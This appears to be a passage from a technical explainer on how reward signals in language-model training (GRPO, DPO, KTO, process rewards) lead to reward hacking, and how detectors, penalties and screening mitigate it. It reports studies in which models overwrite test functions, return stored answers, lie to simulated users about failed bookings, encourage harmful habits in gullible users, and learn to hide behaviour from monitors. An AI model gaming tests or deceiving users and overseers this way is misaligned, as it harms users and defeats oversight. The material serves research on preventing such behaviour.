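With process rewards, a person or a trained model scores each step, and the algorithm uses these scores instead of a single final reward or alongside it. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with a reward for each reasoning step outperformed GRPO with a single reward for the outcome. However, Sullivan and Koller note that training a process reward model requires expensive human labels for individual steps, and that such models are particularly vulnerable to reward hacking. Jang adds that per-token rewards for language models are often misspecified, because whether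 an answer is helpful or a program passes depends on the whole response.

Sampling can replace the human labels. To score a step, the algorithm completes the response several times from that point and averages the outcomes. Scoring a response with ten steps, at eight completions per step, takes 80 additional partial responses. The estimate also has the same weakness as the outcome reward, since a step that sets up an exploit will score highly if the exploit earns the reward.

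### Function-level labels with KTO

Programs divide into parts that can be tested separately. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, used this to give KTO a desirability label for each function as well as for the whole program. A strong coding model rewrote reference solutions as several functions and generated unit tests for each function. The model in training then filled in the function bodies. To label a function, the researchers inserted it into the reference program and ran its tests, so errors in the model's other functions couldn't affect the label.

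The loss is the ordinary KTO term for the whole program plus a KTO term averaged over its functions. Suppose a failing program has four functions, one of them faulty, and both terms use $\beta=0.1$ and equal weights. The program's label contributes −0.025 to every token's multiplier, while the function labels add 0.006 for tokens in the correct functions and subtract 0.006 for those in the faulty one. At the start of training, the multipliers are therefore about −0.019 and −0.031. The correct functions still lose probability, but less than they would from the program's label alone. A larger weight on the function labels could stop this loss, but when the researchers doubled the weight, results on most benchmarks got slightly worse.

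The table shows the percentage of problems solved on BigCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks:

| Model | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |

Nechnech and colleagues report gains over KTO of 11.5%, 11.3% and 4.9%, but these are relative. The benchmark has 148 problems, so the differences are one, two and one problems, respectively. Improvements on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, were between 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points. The direction was the same across three random seeds, which makes a small real effect plausible.

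The evidence that the labels identify the faulty functions is much stronger. When the researchers replaced the functions labelled faulty with reference versions, 74.9% of failing programs passed. Replacing randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled correct repaired 1.2%.

Some programs passed the original tests even though one of their functions failed its own tests. These cases are the most relevant to exploits, because if B kept its stored answers in a helper function, new tests with other inputs would expose the helper while the whole program still passed. When the researchers ignored the function labels there, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to that of ordinary KTO, so most of the small benefit seems to come from these cases.

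The method needs reliable tests, programs that divide into testable functions, and new samples from each model it trains. Training on labels from a cheaper judge, GPT-5.4 mini, made the model worse. The judge agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones.

### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

Credit also goes to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In 2025, researchers tested whether training on this reasoning can teach reward hacking even if every answer in the training data is honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model did it in 28% of its responses. The researchers kept only responses with honest programs, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on these 146 examples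 without the system prompt.

The fine-tuned model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same responses with the system prompt left in place reduced cheating. Every training answer was honest in both runs, so the researchers attributed the increase to the reasoning. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token a multiplier of 1, so it reinforced this reasoning along with the honest programs that followed.

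Readers questioned how surprising this was, because if most of the traces openly considered cheating, the training data was clean only in a narrow sense. The researchers replied that most traces were not suspicious. Of ten random traces, they judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. Another reader suggested that the automatic judge had missed some cheating programs. The researchers said they had found and removed two or three such cases by hand, and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

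A more serious gap is that the experiment didn't include training on the programs alone, without their reasoning. Several readers asked for this test, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. But in all three models, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. Some of the effect could come from subtler patterns that a model picks up from its own outputs, but the results with other models suggest that the visible reasoning matters too.

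The researchers don't think this explains why leading models cheat today, since developers don't normally train this way, but it does show a limit of labelling outcomes correctly. The fine-tuning resembled rejection sampling, with no failures for comparison. GRPO contrasts failures with successes, so it would discourage thinking about the tests if such thinking is more common in cheating responses than in honest ones, as one would expect, but the experiment didn't test this.

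### What reward reinforces

The result fits a broader argument about what reward does. In REINFORCE and PPO, the reward only scales an update, which strengthens whatever computations made the rewarded response likely. The model doesn't receive the reward as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the model to represent it. On this view, a model that earns rewards by writing correct median functions becomes better at writing them, but need not acquire the goal of earning rewards. The argument implies that designers should treat reward as a tool for shaping the model's computations rather than as a description of what the model will try to achieve.

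One objection is that training selects for models that get high rewards, so it should eventually produce models that seek them. Defenders of the argument reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people generally try to have as many children as possible, because evolution selected for reproductive success. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it during training. If only correct programs earn rewards, a model that cares about correctness and one that cares about reward get the same updates, and we can't tell them apart by their training scores.

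Critics object that many systems do plan. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. With enough search, its choices converge on those that maximise the true reward, whatever mistakes the network makes about particular positions. It will give up pieces to secure a win, because only winning is rewarded. These critics see the network as a way to speed up the search, and the reward as the target of the whole system.

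The defenders respond that in practice most of AlphaZero's strength comes from an evaluation it learned from past rewards, and that its search uses this evaluation more than the reward itself. The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "target". The argument's original proponent later added a note that it addresses model-free policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly without searching a model of the world, but also expected similar conclusions to hold for model-based methods. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are model-free training methods, but a language model trained with them may still plan in its written reasoning.

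Language models also weaken the argument's premise that a model early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders, so a language model may consider them from the first step, as GPT-4o-mini did. The argument's proponent has since conceded that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts, so how often this happens is an empirical question.

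Training is also more certain to strengthen the written words of a response than the hidden computation behind them. The score function points in the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of those tokens fastest. That change may strengthen the computation that produced the tokens this time, or a different one that would produce the same text.

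## How each signal leads to reward hacking

A model can learn an exploit without thinking about reward, as long as the exploit's multiplier is positive on average. The table gives the starting multipliers for the four median programs, where B is the exploit that returns stored answers. DPO and KTO use $\beta=0.1$, and the value for a response that appears in several pairs is the sum of its multipliers.

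| Feedback and method | A (correct) | B (exploit) | C (fails) | D (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model scores, REINFORCE | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward-model scores, GRPO | 0.47 | 1.41 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Verifier rewards, GRPO | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pairs "A over C" and "B over D", DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Pair "B over A", DPO | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| All six possible pairs, DPO | 0.040 | 0.108 | −0.074 | −0.074 |
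| Labels from the tests, KTO | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because developers choose a separate learning rate for each method and the widely used Adam optimiser cancels any constant factor in the gradient. The 56-fold difference between GRPO's 1.41 and KTO's 0.025 for B is therefore not meaningful.

B gets the highest reward-model score, but A and B get the same verifier reward and the same label from the tests. With preference pairs, the result depends on which responses are compared.

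In the row for all six pairs, judges choose with the odds that the Bradley-Terry model derives from the reward-model scores. B's total is then 2.7 times A's, close to the threefold ratio under GRPO. Comparisons therefore remove little of the bias if the judge's preferences match the reward model's scores. Converting the scores to binary labels can remove the bias or make it worse, depending on the threshold. A threshold of 1 makes both A and B desirable, while a threshold of 2.5 makes only B desirable, so KTO would penalise the correct program.

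### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of this problem. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

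They optimised in two ways: with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept improving. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

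The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. True quality peaks at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning, and further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit when they checked it up to $n=60{,}000$.

Best-of-n sampling has no multiplier because it doesn't update the model. Its gold score still falls, so selecting responses by a flawed score is enough to cause over-optimisation.

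Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why true quality declines. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real. True quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline needs a different kind of noise or another cause, such as a proxy that becomes less reliable on unusual responses.

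Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Much like stopping the run early, the KL penalty made training settle closer to the initial model, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their hyperparameters.

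### Which reward errors do harm

These curves measure the combined effect of all a proxy's errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, separate the errors by asking which responses gain probability during training. In a model with one logit per response, exact policy-gradient training changes the logit of $y$ at the rate

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $V$ is the current average proxy reward. A response gains quickly only if it is already fairly likely and scores above average. This leads to five kinds of error:

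| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Example on the median prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: reward hacking | B scores 3.0 and A scores 2.0 |
| A bad response scores between the average and the best, and starts out likelier than the best | Harmful: slow progress | C gets half credit and is more common than A |
| A response gets a wrong score that is still below average | Usually benign | C scores 1.0 instead of 0.5 |
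| A very unlikely response gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | The model almost never writes the exploit |
| A mediocre but likely response scores too low | Can be beneficial | D gets nothing for handling odd-length lists |

The beneficial case is the least intuitive. Suppose the true reward is 1 for A, 0.8 for D and −1 for the other programs, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.01 for A and 0.4 for D. The average reward is −0.26, so D's logit grows at a rate of 0.42 and A's at only 0.013. D becomes more likely and A even rarer. Once D dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and A's advantage is only 0.2, so A's probability recovers very slowly.

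If the proxy gives D −1 instead, the average starts at −0.98. A's logit grows at 0.020 while all the other logits fall, so training reaches the best program sooner with the proxy than with the true reward. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough.

The result on unlikely responses gives limited protection against exploits. The proof holds only if the wrongly scored responses start with a small probability, and the limit on that probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. If a rare exploit has the highest proxy reward, a long enough training run can still find and reinforce it.

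The proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and policies whose logits are linear in the parameters, but the paper also tests the idea by training a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave partial credit of 0.5 for each instruction followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

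Shang and colleagues also used the theory to evaluate reward models. The standard measure is how often a reward model ranks the better response first. Their version ignores ranking errors in which the worse responses all score below the language model's average, since these should gain little probability. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than the standard one. However, its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so most of the variation in improvement remains unexplained.

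### Normalisation and partial credit

Partial credit causes a further problem in GRPO. If every response in a group fails and scores zero, the group gives no update. But if small bonuses separate the failures, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages.

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compares a binary reward with a dense one on physics problems. The binary reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The dense reward also adds 0.10 for a boxed answer, 0.15 for recognised units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction, subtracts 0.25 for violating a conservation law, and caps the total at 1. A wrong answer can therefore earn 0.45 for its presentation.

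In Yang's worked example, four correct answers each get a reward of 1, and four wrong ones get 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 and 0. GRPO's formula gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.96 and the wrong ones −0.45, −0.83, −0.96 and −1.59. The best-presented wrong answer's penalty is less than half the −1 it would get with a binary reward.

Suppose the model had produced only the four wrong answers. Their advantages would be +1.23, +0.31, 0 and −1.54. The best-presented one would get a larger advantage than the correct answers did in the mixed group. Dividing all the bonuses by 100 would not change these advantages.

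Yang used the two rewards to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads images as well as text, with a close relative of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way. After 60 steps, the binary reward was ahead on three of four open-ended benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Binary reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 45.4 | 40.5 |
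| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 37.0 | 37.7 |

The comparison used one random seed. Across three runs with the binary reward, PhysReason scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the gap on that benchmark, the largest in the table, is also the least certain. The standard deviations on PhysOlym-A and OlympiadBench-Physics were 1.7 and 1.5 points, which makes the gaps on those benchmarks more convincing.

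Yang attributes the result to reward hacking. The dense reward changed the order of 14.3% of response pairs within groups, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers, where it rewarded presentation over physics. These figures fit that explanation, but the benchmark scores alone don't show that the model began to write well-presented wrong answers more often. The experiment also left out problems that the model never solved, so it probably understates the damage a dense reward could do on very hard ones.

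### Adding a second reward

Developers often add a reward for something they want, such as short answers or fast programs. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li, Woo and colleagues show that this can destroy performance on the main task. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and another for using fewer than 200 tokens.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Mean length in tokens |
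|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Reward only if both correct and brief | 0.219 | 9 |
| Correctness, with a bonus for brevity if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

Three of the combinations led the model to guess without showing any working. With equal weights, a long correct solution and a short wrong guess each earn 0.5, while a short lucky guess earns 1. Guessing is therefore the better policy unless the model can often solve the problem within 200 tokens. When the reward requires an answer to be both correct and short, a long correct solution earns nothing, so lucky guesses are again the easiest source of reward. The bonus in the last row avoids this problem because a wrong answer earns nothing for being short.

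Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple model with two behaviours. One always earns the secondary reward, while the other can earn the main reward but sometimes fails to. If the two rewards are combined symmetrically, GRPO's average update eventually selects the easier behaviour, even if the policy initially favours the harder one.

Unequal weights fail for a different reason. Another experiment combined a reward for correctness with a reward for any negative final answer, which imitated a faulty grader. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. After training on correctness alone, Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly about 31% of the time, which would earn an average combined reward of about 0.28 with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers. A model that always gives negative answers is right only 2–3% of the time and earns about 0.12.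 Yet training with those weights led to nearly 100% negative answers, so GRPO ended with a policy that was worse even by the combined reward.

Li and colleagues attribute this to normalisation. On a hard problem where all eight responses are wrong, the combined reward is 0.1 for a negative answer and 0 for any other. If one of the eight is negative, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages. In these experiments, reducing the weight delayed the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B but didn't prevent it, though a weight of 0.1 was safe for Qwen3-4B in the same setting.

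Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, also collapsed. However, the main comparison tested it only with equal weights, where the combined reward is higher for the exploit even before normalisation. Testing it with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would show how much of the problem comes from normalisation.

The same thing happened with code when programs earned a second reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.108, and 91% of its programs exited almost immediately. Li and colleagues designed these secondary rewards to be easy to earn, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary rewards have this effect.

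### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can still be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model whose score can rise while quality falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. SLiC trains on pairs with a hinge loss, so its multiplier stays constant until the margin between the two responses reaches a target, and is zero after that.

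They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

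With a small $\beta$, which allows more drift, models often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the least affected of the three methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This is consistent with IPO's multiplier changing sign once the margin passes the target, while DPO's multiplier only shrinks.

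The cause lies in what a set of pairs leaves undetermined. Suppose judges compare only A and C, and pick A 82% of the time. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A is 4.5 times as likely as C. Both of these policies satisfy that condition:

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Second | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

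The second policy almost always returns stored answers, yet it has the same loss as the first because B appears in no pair. The starting point and the way the network's shared parameters change during training determine which policy training reaches. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network and a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

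This is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied, and it isn't always harmful. In the summarisation experiments, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell while win rates improved. Performance declined only after the likelihood had fallen past a certain point.

A reward model can be hacked when training produces responses that it scores wrongly. Offline DPO can increase the probability of a response that no judge has seen or scored. Online DPO has a judge evaluate such responses, but this helps only if the judge recognises the exploit.

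A policy can also learn an exploit directly from preference pairs if the judges have a consistent bias, such as preferring longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the over-optimisation.

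Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so a developer would have to judge the model's responses to notice the decline.

Reward hacking is a loose term for this decline. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is not well defined for methods without a separate reward. A falling win rate could come from an exploit such as excessive length, or from the model drifting into poor text.

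### Thumbs-up labels from users

A user's thumbs up or thumbs down can serve directly as a label for KTO. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated repeated training on such ratings. In each round, a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked with users played by another language model. Conversations with especially good or bad ratings became desirable or undesirable examples for KTO, and the updated chatbot was used in the next round.

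There were four settings, with 128,000 different starting points:

| Setting | Why the feedback is unreliable | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Some users reward encouragement of harmful habits | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | The user can't see that the booking failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user enjoys the action in the short term | To leave out the risks |
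| Political questions | Users reward agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The starting model had been through safety training and rarely misbehaved in most of these settings. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments all the users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a small share of "gameable" users, whose background descriptions suggested gullibility or heavy dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Other cues were enough to produce this effect when the descriptions didn't present the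 users as gullible.

KTO's tolerance of noisy labels doesn't help here. If a random 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, negative labels would outnumber positive ones by 49 to 1 and the model would learn to avoid giving it. But when the context reveals which users will reward harmful advice, nearly all the labels it gets in their conversations are positive. The model can then satisfy both groups by giving harmful advice only to the users who reward it, which leaves KTO few conflicting labels to discount.

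Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests were also poor at detecting the problem without the added data. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

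Another remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data or relabel them as undesirable. This often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, a subtler behaviour that the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the clear cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

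Williams and colleagues argue that imperfect feedback is the cause, not KTO. In preliminary experiments, they got similar results with a variant of expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate its highest-rated responses. The multipliers support their view, since GRPO would also reinforce a successful lie if a thumbs up were used as a reward of 1. A more capable optimiser might find such strategies faster.

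In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the feedback came from language models, some of which were told to reward bad behaviour, so the results can't show how often real users would reward it. They concede that the setting with risky advice is unrealistic, but their argument depends only on there being a small group of real users with predictable weaknesses. Paid annotators have weaknesses too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share.

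### Signal type, label quality and optimisation pressure

None of these experiments establishes whether scores, pairs or labels are the most prone to reward hacking. They differ in the type of signal, in how reliable the feedback was, and in how hard training pushed against it:

| Experiment | Signal | Source of feedback | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Scores | Reward model trained on a larger one's choices | New samples |
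| Li and colleagues | Combined rewards | Correct-answer check and a deliberately easy reward | New samples |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pairs | Existing preference dataset | Fixed dataset |
| Williams and colleagues | Labels | Simulated users, many of them gameable | New samples each round |

The manipulation in the KTO experiment was far more serious than the decline in summary quality under DPO, but the KTO experiment also used much worse labels and let the model repeatedly try out new behaviour on its users. A model trained with DPO on pairs from the same simulated users might well have learned the same strategies.

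The evidence is stronger from experiments that changed one factor and kept the algorithm the same. Yang changed only the reward, Li and colleagues changed only how two rewards were combined, and Williams and colleagues varied the share of gameable users. These comparisons show that the quality and design of the feedback can determine whether a given algorithm learns an exploit.

A fair test of signal type would use one gold model to judge a single set of responses, then turn its judgements into scores, pairs and labels with the same errors. It would also need a common measure of optimisation pressure. KL divergence is a poor choice because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did for a similar change in score. The two methods matched more closely when compared by proxy score, but offline DPO and KTO don't optimise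 such a score directly, so researchers would have to compute it from samples of each trained model's responses.

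## Changing the signal to reduce reward hacking

Suppose the verifier has passed programs A and B, and a second check flags B for returning stored answers. The check could be a hand-written rule, another language model, or a probe (a small classifier that takes the trained model's internal activations as input). The developer must then decide what to do with B's multiplier. With GRPO, that decision also changes the multipliers of the other three programs.

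### Penalising or discarding a flagged response

The developer can set B's reward to 0, remove B from the group before computing the mean and standard deviation, or compute the advantages as usual and then set B's advantage to 0. The last column shows B's probability after one averaged step in the toy model, starting from 0.25.

| Correction | A | B | C and D | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
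| None | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Set B's reward to 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.21 |
| Remove B before normalising | 1.41 | none | −0.71 | 0.24 |
| Set B's advantage to zero afterwards | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.26 |
| False alarm: set A's reward to 0 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.37 |

Only the penalty directly lowers B's probability. If the developer sets B's advantage to zero after normalising, B's probability rises slightly, because the remaining advantages sum to −1 and B gains some of the probability that C and D lose. Removing B before normalising avoids this.

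A false alarm does more harm than a missed hack. If the check flags A by mistake, the penalty leaves B, the exploit, as the only successful program in the group and raises its multiplier to 1.73. Discarding A instead of penalising it would avoid giving A a negative multiplier, but B's multiplier would still be 1.41.

A reward of 0 also treats the exploit as an ordinary failure. In a group of B and three failing programs, all four rewards are zero, so the model does not learn to avoid B. This matters when the detector misses some hacks. Let $R$ be the reward for passing, $P$ the penalty subtracted when the detector catches a hack, and $q$ the share of hacks it catches. A hack earns $R-qP$ on average, which is less than a failure's 0 only if $P>R/q$. If the detector catches 90% of hacks, the penalty must therefore be at least 11% larger than the reward, and a larger penalty does more harm with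 each false alarm.

### The same corrections for pairs and labels

When the preferred program in a pair cheated, the right correction depends on the other program. Reversing "B over A" correctly gives A a starting multiplier of +0.05 and B one of −0.05, but reversing "B over D" reinforces D, which crashes. A developer who knows that B cheated, but not whether the other program is good, does better to drop the pair. Dropping is also safer if the check wrongly flags A in "A over C", because reversing that pair trains the model towards a failing program, while dropping it loses only one training example. However, if the developer drops every pair containing B, the loss no longer constrains B's probability, which is how DPO can over-optimise.

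With desirability labels, the developer can relabel B as undesirable, which changes its starting multiplier from +0.025 to −0.025. A stays at +0.025 because KTO doesn't compare the responses in a group. With one desirable and three undesirable examples, the weighting rule that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend puts $\lambda_D$ between 3 and 4.5 times $\lambda_U$. If it is 3 times $\lambda_U$, the ratio of A's multiplier to each other program's is 3 to −1, the same as under GRPO with the penalty. If a false alarm flags A instead of B, A's starting multiplier becomes −0.025 and B's stays at +0.025.

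These versions follow from the formulas, but the detector experiments below don't test them because they all used GRPO. Williams and colleagues did try both removing and relabelling harmful conversations with KTO, and neither worked reliably.

### Penalties and screening in a coding benchmark

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares penalising with discarding, which it calls screening. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, and a deliberate flaw let the model overwrite the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

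Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without intervention, the model discovered the flaw, typically within 80 to 100 steps. The trained models cheated in 79% of their responses, and in another 14% they solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway.

The penalty equaled the reward for a correct solution, while screening kept flagged responses out of the update. The researchers ran each combination of detector and intervention three times. They measured hacking with the flaw present and coding performance with it removed.

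With a perfect detector, which used the true labels, hacking stayed near 0% under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. The researchers attribute the small rise under screening to correct solutions that also overwrote the tests. These still earned the full reward, so overwriting became more common. With both methods, the models solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw, which they could not fully explain.

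Imperfect detectors separated the two interventions more clearly:

- A simulated detector with 90% accuracy, used as a penalty, left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of the three runs learned the exploit.
- A probe was only 80% accurate during training, but with the penalty no run learned to hack. With screening, one did.
- A language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, although it caught 85–95% of the hacks. The penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned to hack. With either intervention, the models learned much less about coding than they did with the probe or the true labels.

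Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. At equal detector accuracy, however, screening gave coding scores 2.3 percentage points higher than penalising, probably because credit assignment is coarse. Penalising an honest program by mistake lowers the probability of every token in it, while screening it out only makes the batch smaller.

The failures had identifiable causes. In the environment, a program that passed received a reward of 3.5, and one that ran without passing received 0.5. If the detector misses 10% of hacks and the rest are penalised by 3, hacking earns 0.8 on average, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. By the formula above, the penalty had to exceed 3.33 to make hacking the worse option. In one failed screening run, the detector discarded more than half of all responses, so the few hacks it missed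 dominated the remainder.

The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, which does not change the multipliers. A system prompt encourages the exploit during training, and the developer then removes the prompt, hoping the behaviour will stop. The protection was modest and varied widely between runs.

### A less favourable result with more runs

Three runs are very few when most runs either learn the exploit fully or not at all. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) returned to the coding environment with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. This time, most runs learned to hack despite a standard penalty from a probe or a judge.

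Part of the change is probably due to the probes' training data. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of hacking in this kind of environment, while the standard 2026 probe was trained on general examples of deception and sycophancy. A probe trained on the exploit itself suppressed hacking again. But a developer who already has examples of an exploit can often repair the tests instead.

A detector's accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors matched or beat real detectors that were at least as accurate. When errors are random, every hack is equally likely to be penalised. A real detector consistently misses some exploits, and neither penalties nor screening can stop these because they keep their full reward every time.

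Penalising what a detector catches can also teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Wong and colleagues now recommend screening over penalties for probes, although the hacking rates in the first benchmark suggested the opposite. For judges, screening did not help, but more capable judges did better. Larger penalties reduced hacking, but in 40% of the runs with the harshest penalty, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers.

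An agent can discard experiences that would lead to reward hacking without using a hack detector. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), the agent simulates further training with and without each new experience, then scores the two resulting policies using its current estimate of future reward. It discards the experience if including it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

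The method needs initial data free of hacks, and the simulated training adds computation. It can't stop an exploit that already has a high value under the agent's own estimate. The experiments used small control problems, so they give little evidence about how much computation the method would need for language models or how reliable it would be.

### More honest successes in each group

A developer can also weaken an exploit without identifying it. If the cheating response B is the only success in a group of four, GRPO gives it a multiplier of 1.73. The multiplier falls to 1 if the group also contains one honest success, and to 0.58 if it contains two. Training on problems that the model can already solve some of the time therefore reduces the relative benefit of cheating.

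Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing hard problems with easier ones. Every run without a detector learned to hack on the original set, where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, but only 60% of runs did on a set where it initially solved 49%.

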